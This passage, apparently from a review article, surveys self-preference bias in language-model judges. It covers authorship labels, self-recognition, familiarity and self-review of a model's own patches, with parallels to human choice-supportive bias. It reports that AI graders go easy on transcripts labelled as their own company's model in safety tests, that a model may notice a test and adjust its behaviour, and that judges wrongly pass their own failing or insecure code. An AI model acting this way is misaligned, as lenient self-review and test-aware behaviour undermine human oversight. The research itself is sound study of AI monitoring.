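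Real model names also carry reputations. In the earlier experiment with blog posts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, including when Gemini was the judge. Claude's apparent bias toward its own label and Gemini's apparent bias against its own may just reflect a general opinion of the two brands that both models shared. A 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, also cited by Chae and colleagues, found that judges pay closer attention to the authorship label than to the content and use it as a shortcut. The effect of self-labels may be one case of this wider reliance on sources, in which the model treats itself as a trusted source.

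### Anthropic's grading test

Anthropic uses Claude models to review transcripts of what other Claude models did during safety tests. A reviewer that was lenient toward other Claude models could leave dangerous behaviour unreported, so Anthropic tests new models for this leniency and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany each release.

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview explains the method. The model being tested grades transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some of them, the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributes each transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model, and Anthropic measures how much more lenient the grades are when the transcript is attributed to Claude. In that test, all the transcripts came from a small model in Anthropic's Haiku line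 that was not one of the models being tested. No model was grading its own work, so any difference had to come from the label.

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when the system prompt identified it as Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between, with noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test.

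Later models have not improved steadily. Anthropic saw the tendency again in Claude Opus 4.7, which also favored text labeled as its own in the story experiment. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported no significant bias. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported the first clear bias since Opus 4.7, but it was only 0.1 points out of ten. A shift that small would matter only for transcripts already close to whatever score triggers human review.

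The bias could be larger in everyday use if models recognise the test. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, often recognises tests, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's general behaviour audit, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but cheema argues that the company gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audit is separate from the grading test, but a prompt that explicitly names a transcript's author might reveal the test's purpose, and a model that noticed could correct its score.

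### Why some label tests find nothing

The result for Mythos 5 was null, and Khullar and colleagues similarly found that a statement of authorship alone hardly changed models' ratings of code and agent actions. These findings can be compatible with the label effects above, because the tests differ in several ways that affect what they can detect.

The type of task probably matters most. No fact settles whether 20 story ingredients are original, so a judge has to rely on something else, such as the label. But whether a code patch works, or whether an agent broke a rule by granting itself extra permissions, doesn't depend on who did it. Chae and colleagues leave open whether their effect would also appear on tasks with checkable answers. The human experiment suggests that having a correct answer may not be enough to prevent it. Participants solved only about three in five of the logic problems,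 and many changed their view of an argument when it seemed to come from someone else. If the label affects judgments because the judge is uncertain, it should have little effect on a strong model reviewing easy code and more effect when the model can't properly assess the code.

The measured bias also depends on which conditions are compared, as the four judges in the earlier table show. A researcher who compared "your own" with no label would find no effect in GPT-5.5 and would conclude that Llama 4 Maverick underrates its own text. Comparing "your own" with "another language model" shows a clear gap in both. For Claude Opus 4.7, the label "another language model" has no effect compared with no label. An experiment with only two of the three conditions can therefore miss a bias, and two teams could report opposite results for the same model without either making an error.

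Averaging can hide an effect in a similar way. In the research proposals, the novelty ratings showed self-favouritism and the feasibility ratings showed self-criticism, so an average of the two would have shown much less of either. A small effect also takes many ratings to detect. Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 ratings in the labeled round, and an experiment with a few dozen could easily miss a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

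A label that names a model works as a self-label only if the judge identifies the name as its own. Without its hidden instruction, GPT-4o may treat "ChatGPT wrote this" as a statement about another model. Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism after a reminder that it was Claude, which fits this explanation. Tests that use the words "your own" avoid the problem because the model doesn't have to recognise its name.

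## Judging unlabelled text: self-recognition, familiarity and real quality

Many evaluations show the judge two answers marked A and B without saying who wrote them. If the judge favours its own answer, an authorship label can't be the cause. The judge may recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason, or it may prefer the kind of text it would produce, whoever wrote it. Its answer may also have been better, and much of the research since 2024 has tried to rule that out.

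### Recognising one's own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, made the best-known case for self-recognition. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all now long out of date, on summaries of news articles. They showed each model two summaries of the same article, its own and one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. The order of the summaries can sway a model (Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the order changed), so the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

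GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to prefer their own. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles, raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. The training did not involve judging quality, so this result is consistent with recognition causing preference.

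The models slightly preferred their old summaries to the ones they wrote after training, which is evidence against the explanation that training improved their writing and made the preference deserved. The researchers also trained models on unrelated properties, such as length and the number of vowels, and trained some to answer "1" every time. These models fell on the same line as the others. Panickssery and colleagues count this in favour of the link, but the answers to both questions could also reflect something simpler, such as how decisively a model chooses between two summaries. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference.

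Preference could also cause apparent self-recognition, since a model that claims whatever looks good to it will seem to recognise the texts it prefers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they thought best. The ten models in *Know Thyself?* attributed 97.7% of the longer texts to the GPT and Claude families, which had written only 40% of them, and often associated those names with high-quality text in their reasoning.

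Models may also recognise their own text more often than their answers show. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards answering no because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". In another, it ruled itself out on the premise that GPT-5 had not been released. Desai and colleagues found that the strongest models of 2026 nearly always name the right company, so these models can act on recognition far more often than GPT-4 could.

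### Preferring familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text that is familiar to them, whether or not they wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

Perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each fragment)

For example, if a model gives every fragment of a sentence a probability of 1/4, the sentence has a perplexity of 4 for that model. If the probabilities are all 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Models write by choosing fragments to which they give a high probability, so their own text usually has a low perplexity for them.

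The researchers used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest bias among the eight models tested. Three of the weaker models undervalued their own answers.

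In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

The figure of 0.52 probably overstates the bias. It comes from 2,238 comparisons, and people chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of them. Many of those wins were probably clear enough that almost any judge would have agreed. The 278 losses were probably closer, so even a fair judge would have disagreed with people more often on those.

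Wataoka and colleagues then compared judgments with perplexity. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity text, and four of the original six did so more strongly than people. At a given perplexity, most judges were about as likely to choose another model's text as their own. This suggests that self-preference may be a side effect of familiarity. But they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so they didn't test this explanation on it.

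Familiarity doesn't always produce a preference. In the blind round with story ingredients, Chae and colleagues found no clear self-preference overall, even though each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. Those selections contained no prose by the judge, so familiarity may matter only when the judge can respond to writing style.

### When the preference is deserved

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own, so counting how often it does can't distinguish good judgment from bias. Suppose model A gives its own answers an average of 8.0 out of 10, and a neutral panel of other models gives the answers of a rival, B, an average of 6.2. To understand the 1.8-point gap, researchers also need A's scores for B's answers and the panel's scores for A's answers.

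| Judge | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Neutral panel | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The panel scores A's answers 0.8 points higher than B's, so by its standards that much of the gap reflects quality. A also scores B's answers 0.3 points higher than the panel does, which suggests that A is a lenient grader. Neither quality nor leniency explains the remaining 0.7 points.

The 0.7 may not be favouritism. Suppose that A got a quarter of the questions wrong, and that the whole 0.7 comes from those questions. Then A overrates its wrong answers by 2.8 points on top of its usual leniency, since a quarter of 2.8 is 0.7. A may do this because it doesn't understand the questions well enough to see the mistakes, in which case it should also overrate other models' wrong answers to the same questions. The problem doesn't show in the scores A gives B, because many of B's mistakes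 are on questions that A can answer, and A spots those.

The researchers therefore ask A to rate other models' wrong answers to the questions A got wrong, and it overrates them by 2.4 points. One quarter of 2.4 is 0.6, so uncertainty about hard questions explains 0.6 of the 0.7 points.

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 7.0 − 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Leniency | 6.5 − 6.2 | 0.3 |
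| Uncertainty on hard questions | 0.25 × 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Remainder | 0.25 × (2.8 − 2.4) | 0.1 |

Only the last 0.1 depends on A having written the answers, and it could still come from recognition, familiarity or chance. Real studies rarely measure all four parts at once.

### The same answer before different judges

Researchers can remove the effect of quality by having different judges grade the same answer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can change the result, using 9,312 judgments by four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No judge graded its own text, so the study measures a preference for related models.

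The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 percentage points more than it did other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such gap. But this measure mostly tracked answer quality, with a correlation of 0.95, and the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. When Awuni and colleagues compared each family's own judge with the other judges on the same answers, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points.

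The study also provides the best evidence for the familiarity explanation. Answers from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. Adjusting for perplexity reduced the family preference by 61%. This is a statistical adjustment rather than an experiment, so perplexity might be a proxy for something else that related models share, such as their way of reasoning.

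*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to captions for 4,500 images. Twelve models wrote captions, and each scored the captions from all twelve. After the researchers rescaled the scores to correct for how strictly each model judged and how well each wrote, all twelve still favoured their own captions.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested much newer models on 620 medical questions from practising US doctors. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven judges:

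Rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

A positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight judges had a positive result, ranging from 0.32 to 2.94 positions, with an average of 1.22. The table's average ranks are calculated from how often each judge placed its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Own rank for its answers | Other judges' rank | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
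|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Ranks remove differences in strictness between judges, which can make a model look modest about its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it marked its competitors' answers down even more and ranked its own answer above 94% of theirs.

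The 0.97 figure may understate Claude Opus 5's bias, because no answer can rank above first. The other judges placed Opus's answers about second on average, so they could gain only about one position when Opus judged them, and they gained nearly all of it.

Win rates would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 19% of comparisons but still ranked it slightly higher than the other judges did. In a second test with simulated consultations, Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first place to last as the conversations grew longer, and its win rate dropped from 73% to 30%. At every length, it still ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did.

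Ansari and colleagues also checked whether their scoring criteria had caused the effect. When judges ranked 100 of the questions on overall quality alone, the bias was 1.26 positions. When the researchers added the name of each answer's model on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so judges didn't need names to favour their own answers. Models don't always identify their own names correctly, which may explain why adding names didn't have the same effect as "your own" labels.

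The study can't show whether the preference is a mistake, because doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle be right and the other seven judges wrong. A model is also likely to make the same medical errors when it judges as when it writes. If it wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will recommend the drug and then approve the recommendation. A different judge might catch the error, and the difference between their judgments would count as self-preference.

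### Work that a program can check

A program can check whether some answers are right, which leaves no doubt about which judge to believe. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge work against yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as using no commas. Others were the hidden tests for 177 LiveCodeBench programming problems, and judges had to say whether the code would pass each test.

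The researchers looked only at criteria that the work had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly said it had passed:

Ratio = share of its own failures the judge passed ÷ share of unrelated models' failures it passed

A lenient judge passes many failures, both its own and those of unrelated models, so leniency alone doesn't raise the ratio of the two rates above 1. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed code tests (38%) but about 1.9% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. The next highest ratio was 6, for OpenAI's smaller GPT-oss-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and two of the twelve models were slightly below 1.

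GPT-5 rarely fails, and when it does, the mistakes may be unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the code by how often all twelve judges assessed it correctly. In the four groups where GPT-5 had wrongly passed any of its own failures, its ratio was still between 7 and 15. On tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as the other model's.

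The difficulty of the problems does not easily explain those results, but two models can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread the problem, its code might look correct to another copy of GPT-5 that misread it the same way, while the other model's code might contain a simple slip that GPT-5 notices. The exact size of the ratio is also uncertain. Each problem had about 32 tests, and one mistake can make a program fail many of them, so the 337 failures could come from a fairly small number of programs.

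The pattern was much weaker elsewhere. On IFEval, most of the ratios were between 1.0 and 1.3, and only two were clearly above 1. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 more points out of 100 than a panel of five models did. But Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overlook its own failures than those of other models, with a ratio of 0.71.

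Pombal and colleagues also tested both explanations from 2024 on the nine models with public weights. They asked each judge whether it had written a piece of work, then calculated the ratio separately for "yes" and "no" answers. The ratio was 1.88 for code that the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for their own code that they didn't recognise. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and on IFEval (1.16 against 1.09).

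This fits the idea that recognition causes favouritism, but a judge might also label code as its own because it rates the code highly. It would then also be more likely to mark the code's failed tests as passed. The researchers ran this analysis only on open models, so it excludes GPT-5.

Familiarity didn't fully explain the code results. In the most predictable quarter of the code, where familiarity was more evenly matched, the ratio was still 1.48, but in the same quarter of HealthBench and IFEval it was close to 1. The judges' own work was rarely hard for them to predict, so the other quarters contained too little of it for a reliable comparison.

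### Other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to measure how much of self-preference comes from uncertainty. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and repeated the vote:

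Excess self-preference = P(vote for its own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's bad answer)

For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers to open-ended requests an average probability of 37.6%, compared with 32.7% for inferior answers written by other models. The difference was 4.9 points, so 87% of the apparent self-preference did not depend on who wrote the answer.

The researchers repeated the tests from four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. The tests included maths, code and exam questions with known answers, and the open-ended tasks from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), where a majority of three outside models decided which answer was better. On average, votes for other models' bad answers accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have reported. The remaining 10.4% was the judge's additional preference for its own answers.

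That average combines very different results:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The last row comes from one of the two sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. This undermines the evidence that GPT-4 favoured its own work there, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was biased against itself, because the result rests on 59 examples and the replacement summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The method only required both summaries to be worse than the reference.

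Larger models often kept more of their self-preference. On the exam questions, about a third of the raw figure remained for the two large models in the table. The raw figures could also be misleading about which models favoured themselves most. In one set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw figures of the eleven models tested but the highest excess. All the models in this study are old, so the 10.4% is weak evidence about the judges of late 2026. GPT-5's results on code suggest that the remainder can be large in a stronger model.

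Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to uncertainty because judges voting on bad answers were about as undecided about other models' answers as about their own. But this comparison also removes the effect of anything that makes a bad answer attractive regardless of who wrote it, such as length or a confident tone. Uncertainty is therefore a reasonable explanation for much of this share, but probably not all of it.

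The remainder could come from recognition, familiarity or beliefs the judge brings to both tasks. Such beliefs seem a less likely explanation, because the results were similar when the researchers used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Familiarity is harder to rule out, since another model can reach the same wrong answer in a style that is less predictable to the judge.

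### Liking the familiar without owning it

People's biases towards their own things mostly depend on knowing that the things are theirs. People who received a mug knew that they owned it. When Trouche and colleagues disguised people's own arguments as someone else's, those who missed the switch rejected more than half of them. Going by that experiment, a judge that neither sees a label nor recognises its own work should not favour it.

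A model's preference for low-perplexity text looks more like the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, than like an ownership effect. The parallel is imperfect because the model's training data usually contained only similar text, not the text itself. Mere exposure requires no ownership, and people can show the effect without remembering the earlier encounters. The two effects are separate in people, since Beggan found that longer exposure didn't explain why owners liked their drink sleeves more.

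The preference for related models fits this parallel too. In the captions study, LLaVA-1.5 favoured captions by other LLaVA models, and Awuni and colleagues found a family preference although no judge saw its own work. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured the two answers from their own model family by an average of 1.27 positions, almost the same as for their own answers alone. But that average includes the judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much the judge favoured the related model's answer.

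Recognition could produce a similar pattern, because the strongest models identify a company's style better than an individual model's. To separate recognition from familiarity, researchers would need to change whether a judge recognises a text without changing how easily the judge can predict it. This is difficult because the habits that make a text recognisable as a model's own also make it easy for that model to predict.

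## Judging an answer the model has just given

A model reviewing a patch it has just written can identify the patch as its own without a label or a familiar style, because the patch is in the model's own turn of the conversation. The closest human parallel is choice-supportive bias, the tendency to rate an option more highly, or hold to it more firmly, because one has chosen it. Psychologists have tested for this bias since the 1950s, but for most of that time their standard experiment had a flaw that could also affect tests on language models.

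### The free-choice experiment

Brehm, a social psychologist, ran the first experiment of this kind in 1956. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm*, describe the usual procedure. A participant ranks 15 household objects from most to least desirable. The experimenter then offers a choice between two objects with similar ranks, such as the seventh and the ninth, and the participant usually gets to take the chosen one home. Finally, the participant ranks all 15 again. The experimenter calculates a number called the spread:

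Spread = places the chosen object rises + places the rejected object falls

Suppose someone ranks a toaster seventh and a hairdryer ninth, chooses the hairdryer, then reranks the hairdryer seventh and the toaster eighth. The hairdryer rises two places and the toaster falls one, which add up to a spread of 3. Dozens of experiments found a positive average spread. Psychologists usually attributed this to cognitive dissonance, here the discomfort of having given up something good, which people can relieve by thinking better of what they chose and worse of what they rejected.

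Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that the spread can be positive even if nobody changes their mind. People's ratings reflect their preferences imperfectly, and their choices carry extra information about those preferences. For example, a person might rate two posters 7 out of 10 each while really liking one a little more than that and the other a little less:

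| | Poster A | Poster B |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 7 | 7 |
| Real liking, unchanged throughout | 8 | 6 |
| Expected second rating | 8 | 6 |

The person will probably choose A. On the second rating, A should rise by one point on average and B should fall by one, for a spread of 2, although the person likes both posters as much as before. If the experimenter had tossed a coin to decide which poster counted as chosen, the spread would have been +2 half the time and −2 the other half, averaging zero.

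Many early experiments included a control group whose members ranked the objects twice without choosing, but this didn't solve the problem. To make the groups comparable, experimenters dropped the roughly one quarter of choosers who had picked the lower-ranked object. They couldn't drop the matching people from the control group, because no one in it had made a choice.

Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. A child chose between two equally rated stickers, A and B, and then between the rejected one (say, B) and a third, C. Children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the researchers treated anything below 50% as a sign that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But if a child prefers A to B, only three orders of preference are possible (ABC, ACB and CAB), and B ranks above C in just one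 of them. Children whose preferences never change should therefore take B about a third of the time.

### Measuring what choosing does

Chen and Risen had 80 students rank art prints twice and varied when they chose between two of them. Some students chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and the others chose only after it. A choice can't affect a ranking that came before it, yet the late choosers also had a positive spread, meaning that the print they chose rose relative to the one they rejected between the two rankings. The early choosers' spread was only slightly larger. In a second experiment, which made the choice more important, the difference came close to statistical significance (p = 0.06).

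Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), prevented people's preferences from guiding the choice. Participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only nonsense letters. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked. When a computer made the choice, their ratings didn't change.

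In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) combined four experiments that had dealt with the flaw and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier summary of free-choice experiments. They also simulated participants whose preferences never changed, and found that the artificial spread was larger after difficult choices than after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, which may be why the flaw went unnoticed for so long.

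Later evidence is somewhat stronger. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although the result holds in a particular case. The traditional experiment is still flawed, because the late choosers had a positive spread that their choice could not have caused. Choosing an option seems to make people like it more, but by less than the first fifty years of experiments suggested.

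### The same flaw in a test on a model

A language model's scores also vary from run to run, so the poster example applies to drafts too. A model might score two drafts 7 each, pick the first, and then score them 8 and 6. The model may have tended to score the first draft higher from the start, even though the change looks like growing attachment to the draft it chose.

In one of the smaller tests by Khullar and colleagues, the model rates every option in a multiple-choice question, selects one, and rates them all again. A rise in the selected option's score would not be enough to show a bias, because the rise could be artificial. The useful comparison is between prompt formats, since the model makes a choice in each of them and the artificial rise should be about the same size.

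Experimenters can avoid the flaw more directly by deciding the "choice" themselves and inserting it into the model's turn. An inserted answer, like the blind choice between destinations, gives no information about what the model preferred. Selinger and Tapp suggest another solution: fixing the pair of objects in advance instead of selecting it by rank. If preferences are stable, the two rankings are then interchangeable. Swapping them would turn a spread of +2 into −2, so positive and negative spreads should balance out.

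### A patch in the model's own turn

Khullar and colleagues' main experiments avoid the flaw by keeping the work the same and changing only where it appears. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code patches and AI agents' actions either in the same reply as the work, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a fresh context. A model that misunderstands a programming problem should miss the resulting mistake in all three settings, so misunderstanding can't explain why its rating changes.

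For the test of code correctness, the researchers chose software issues that an older model had failed to fix, and ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

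Suppose two passing patches score 9 and 8, and two failing patches score 7 and 3. Each passing patch outscores each failing one, so the AUROC is 1. It stays at 1 if the judge adds a point to all four scores. But if the judge adds two points only to the failing patches, they score 9 and 5. The passing patch now scores higher in two of the four pairings, ties in one and scores lower in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC drops to 2.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.63.

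The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own patch in answer to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. The chance of ranking a random failing patch above a random passing one rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. Scores rose most for failing patches. This may be partly because passing patches already had high scores and less room to rise, but the score is still less useful to a developer trying to catch bad patches.

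The models also underestimated risk. In one test, a judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared in the judge's own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier action. Extreme changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

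The effect was strongest for work the model had actually produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Claude's turn. So a developer who tests a reviewer only on a fixed set of patches from other models could conclude that the follow-up question is harmless, then get worse results when the reviewer checks its own code.

Authorship mattered less in some other tests. Models also rated prewritten computer actions as less risky when these appeared in their own turn, although they hadn't generated any of them. But with prewritten essays on ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essay appeared as their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated essays presented as its own 0.74 points more favourably, while Gemma 3 27B rated them 2.42 points less favourably.

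### Confidence in an inserted answer

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether models are more confident in the same answer when it appears as their own reply than when it appears in the user's message. The researchers gave six open models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. For each question, they inserted each of the four options, either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Models gave their confidence as a percentage or in words from "very low" to "very high", and the researchers also measured the probability that the model would call the answer true.

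| Measure of confidence | Average increase in the own turn, six open models | Increase for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Words, converted to numbers | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals were between about 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when the options appeared in the user's message, and between about 198% and 315% when they appeared in the model's own turn. The gap was especially clear for some wrong answers, which the models gave almost no confidence in the user's message but as much as 60% in their own turn.

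The researchers suggest that, after the model answers, the developer copy the answer into a user message and ask about it there. This reduced the calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, by 9.8 to 26.1 points, depending on the measure. It requires no retraining and also helped with maths problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options. The totals above 100% show that the models were still overconfident.

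A model's calibration error can fall without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model reports 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time, subtracting 30 points from every report would remove the error without changing which answers get the highest confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the patch experiment gives better evidence that placing an answer in the model's own turn makes this separation worse.

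The prompts differed in wording as well as position. When asking for a percentage, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which could explain some of the gap. In Khullar and colleagues' study, stating authorship directly had little effect on how models rated code, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the tasks were very different.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model infers from having given an answer that there was good reason to give it. This inference is sensible in ordinary use, because a model usually gives the answer it rates most likely, but it was mistaken in the experiment because the researchers had chosen the answers. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user, doesn't explain the results either, since it should have made the models more confident in the user's answers.

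### Standing firm and giving way

Users of chat models often see a model defend a wrong answer in one conversation and abandon a right one at the first objection in another. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both tendencies in the same experiment. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and calculated its confidence from the probability it gave each option. A second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced the answer with "xx". The prompt also described a fictional adviser model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, that agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or gave no advice. Gemma then gave a final answer.

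Hiding the answer this way avoids the flaw in the free-choice experiment, because the model has made the same first choice whether or not the prompt shows it. Across all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see the first one and 13.1% when it could. It never changed its answer when it could see the first one and received no advice.

Some of this difference comes from random sampling. The experimenters sampled answers from the model's probabilities, so an unsure model may give a different answer the second time by chance, and seeing the first answer can prevent that. The confidence scores are better evidence of bias. With no advice, Gemma's final confidence was almost perfectly accurate when the first answer was hidden, but 21 points too high when it was visible.

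Three further experiments tested other explanations. One was that the model copied its first answer without rereading the question. To check this, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model switched away from the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was usually rereading the question. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

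The other two experiments used the original comparison between visible and hidden answers:

| Experiment | Changed answer when it was visible | Changed answer when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Invented cities, with the facts in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The experiment with invented cities tested whether written text outweighs what the model remembers from training. The prompt contained all the relevant facts as well as the first answer, and the bias remained. The bias disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another model of similar size, so the presence of an answer was not enough to make Gemma stick with it.

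Opposing advice had too much influence. Suppose the model is 80% sure of option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A. The adviser would pick A with probability 0.3 if B is correct and 0.7 if A is correct. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the model's confidence in B should become:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

In this example, the model should lose about 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. A change that large would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to A. Agreeing advice changed Gemma's confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount.

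The two biases partly cancel when the model can see its answer. Gemma then changed its answer 39% of the time after opposing advice, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues think that training on human approval may make models too deferential, but they note that simple sycophancy would also make models give too much weight to advice that agrees with them. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. These models are now old, and newer ones may weigh advice better.

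### Errors the model leaves uncorrected

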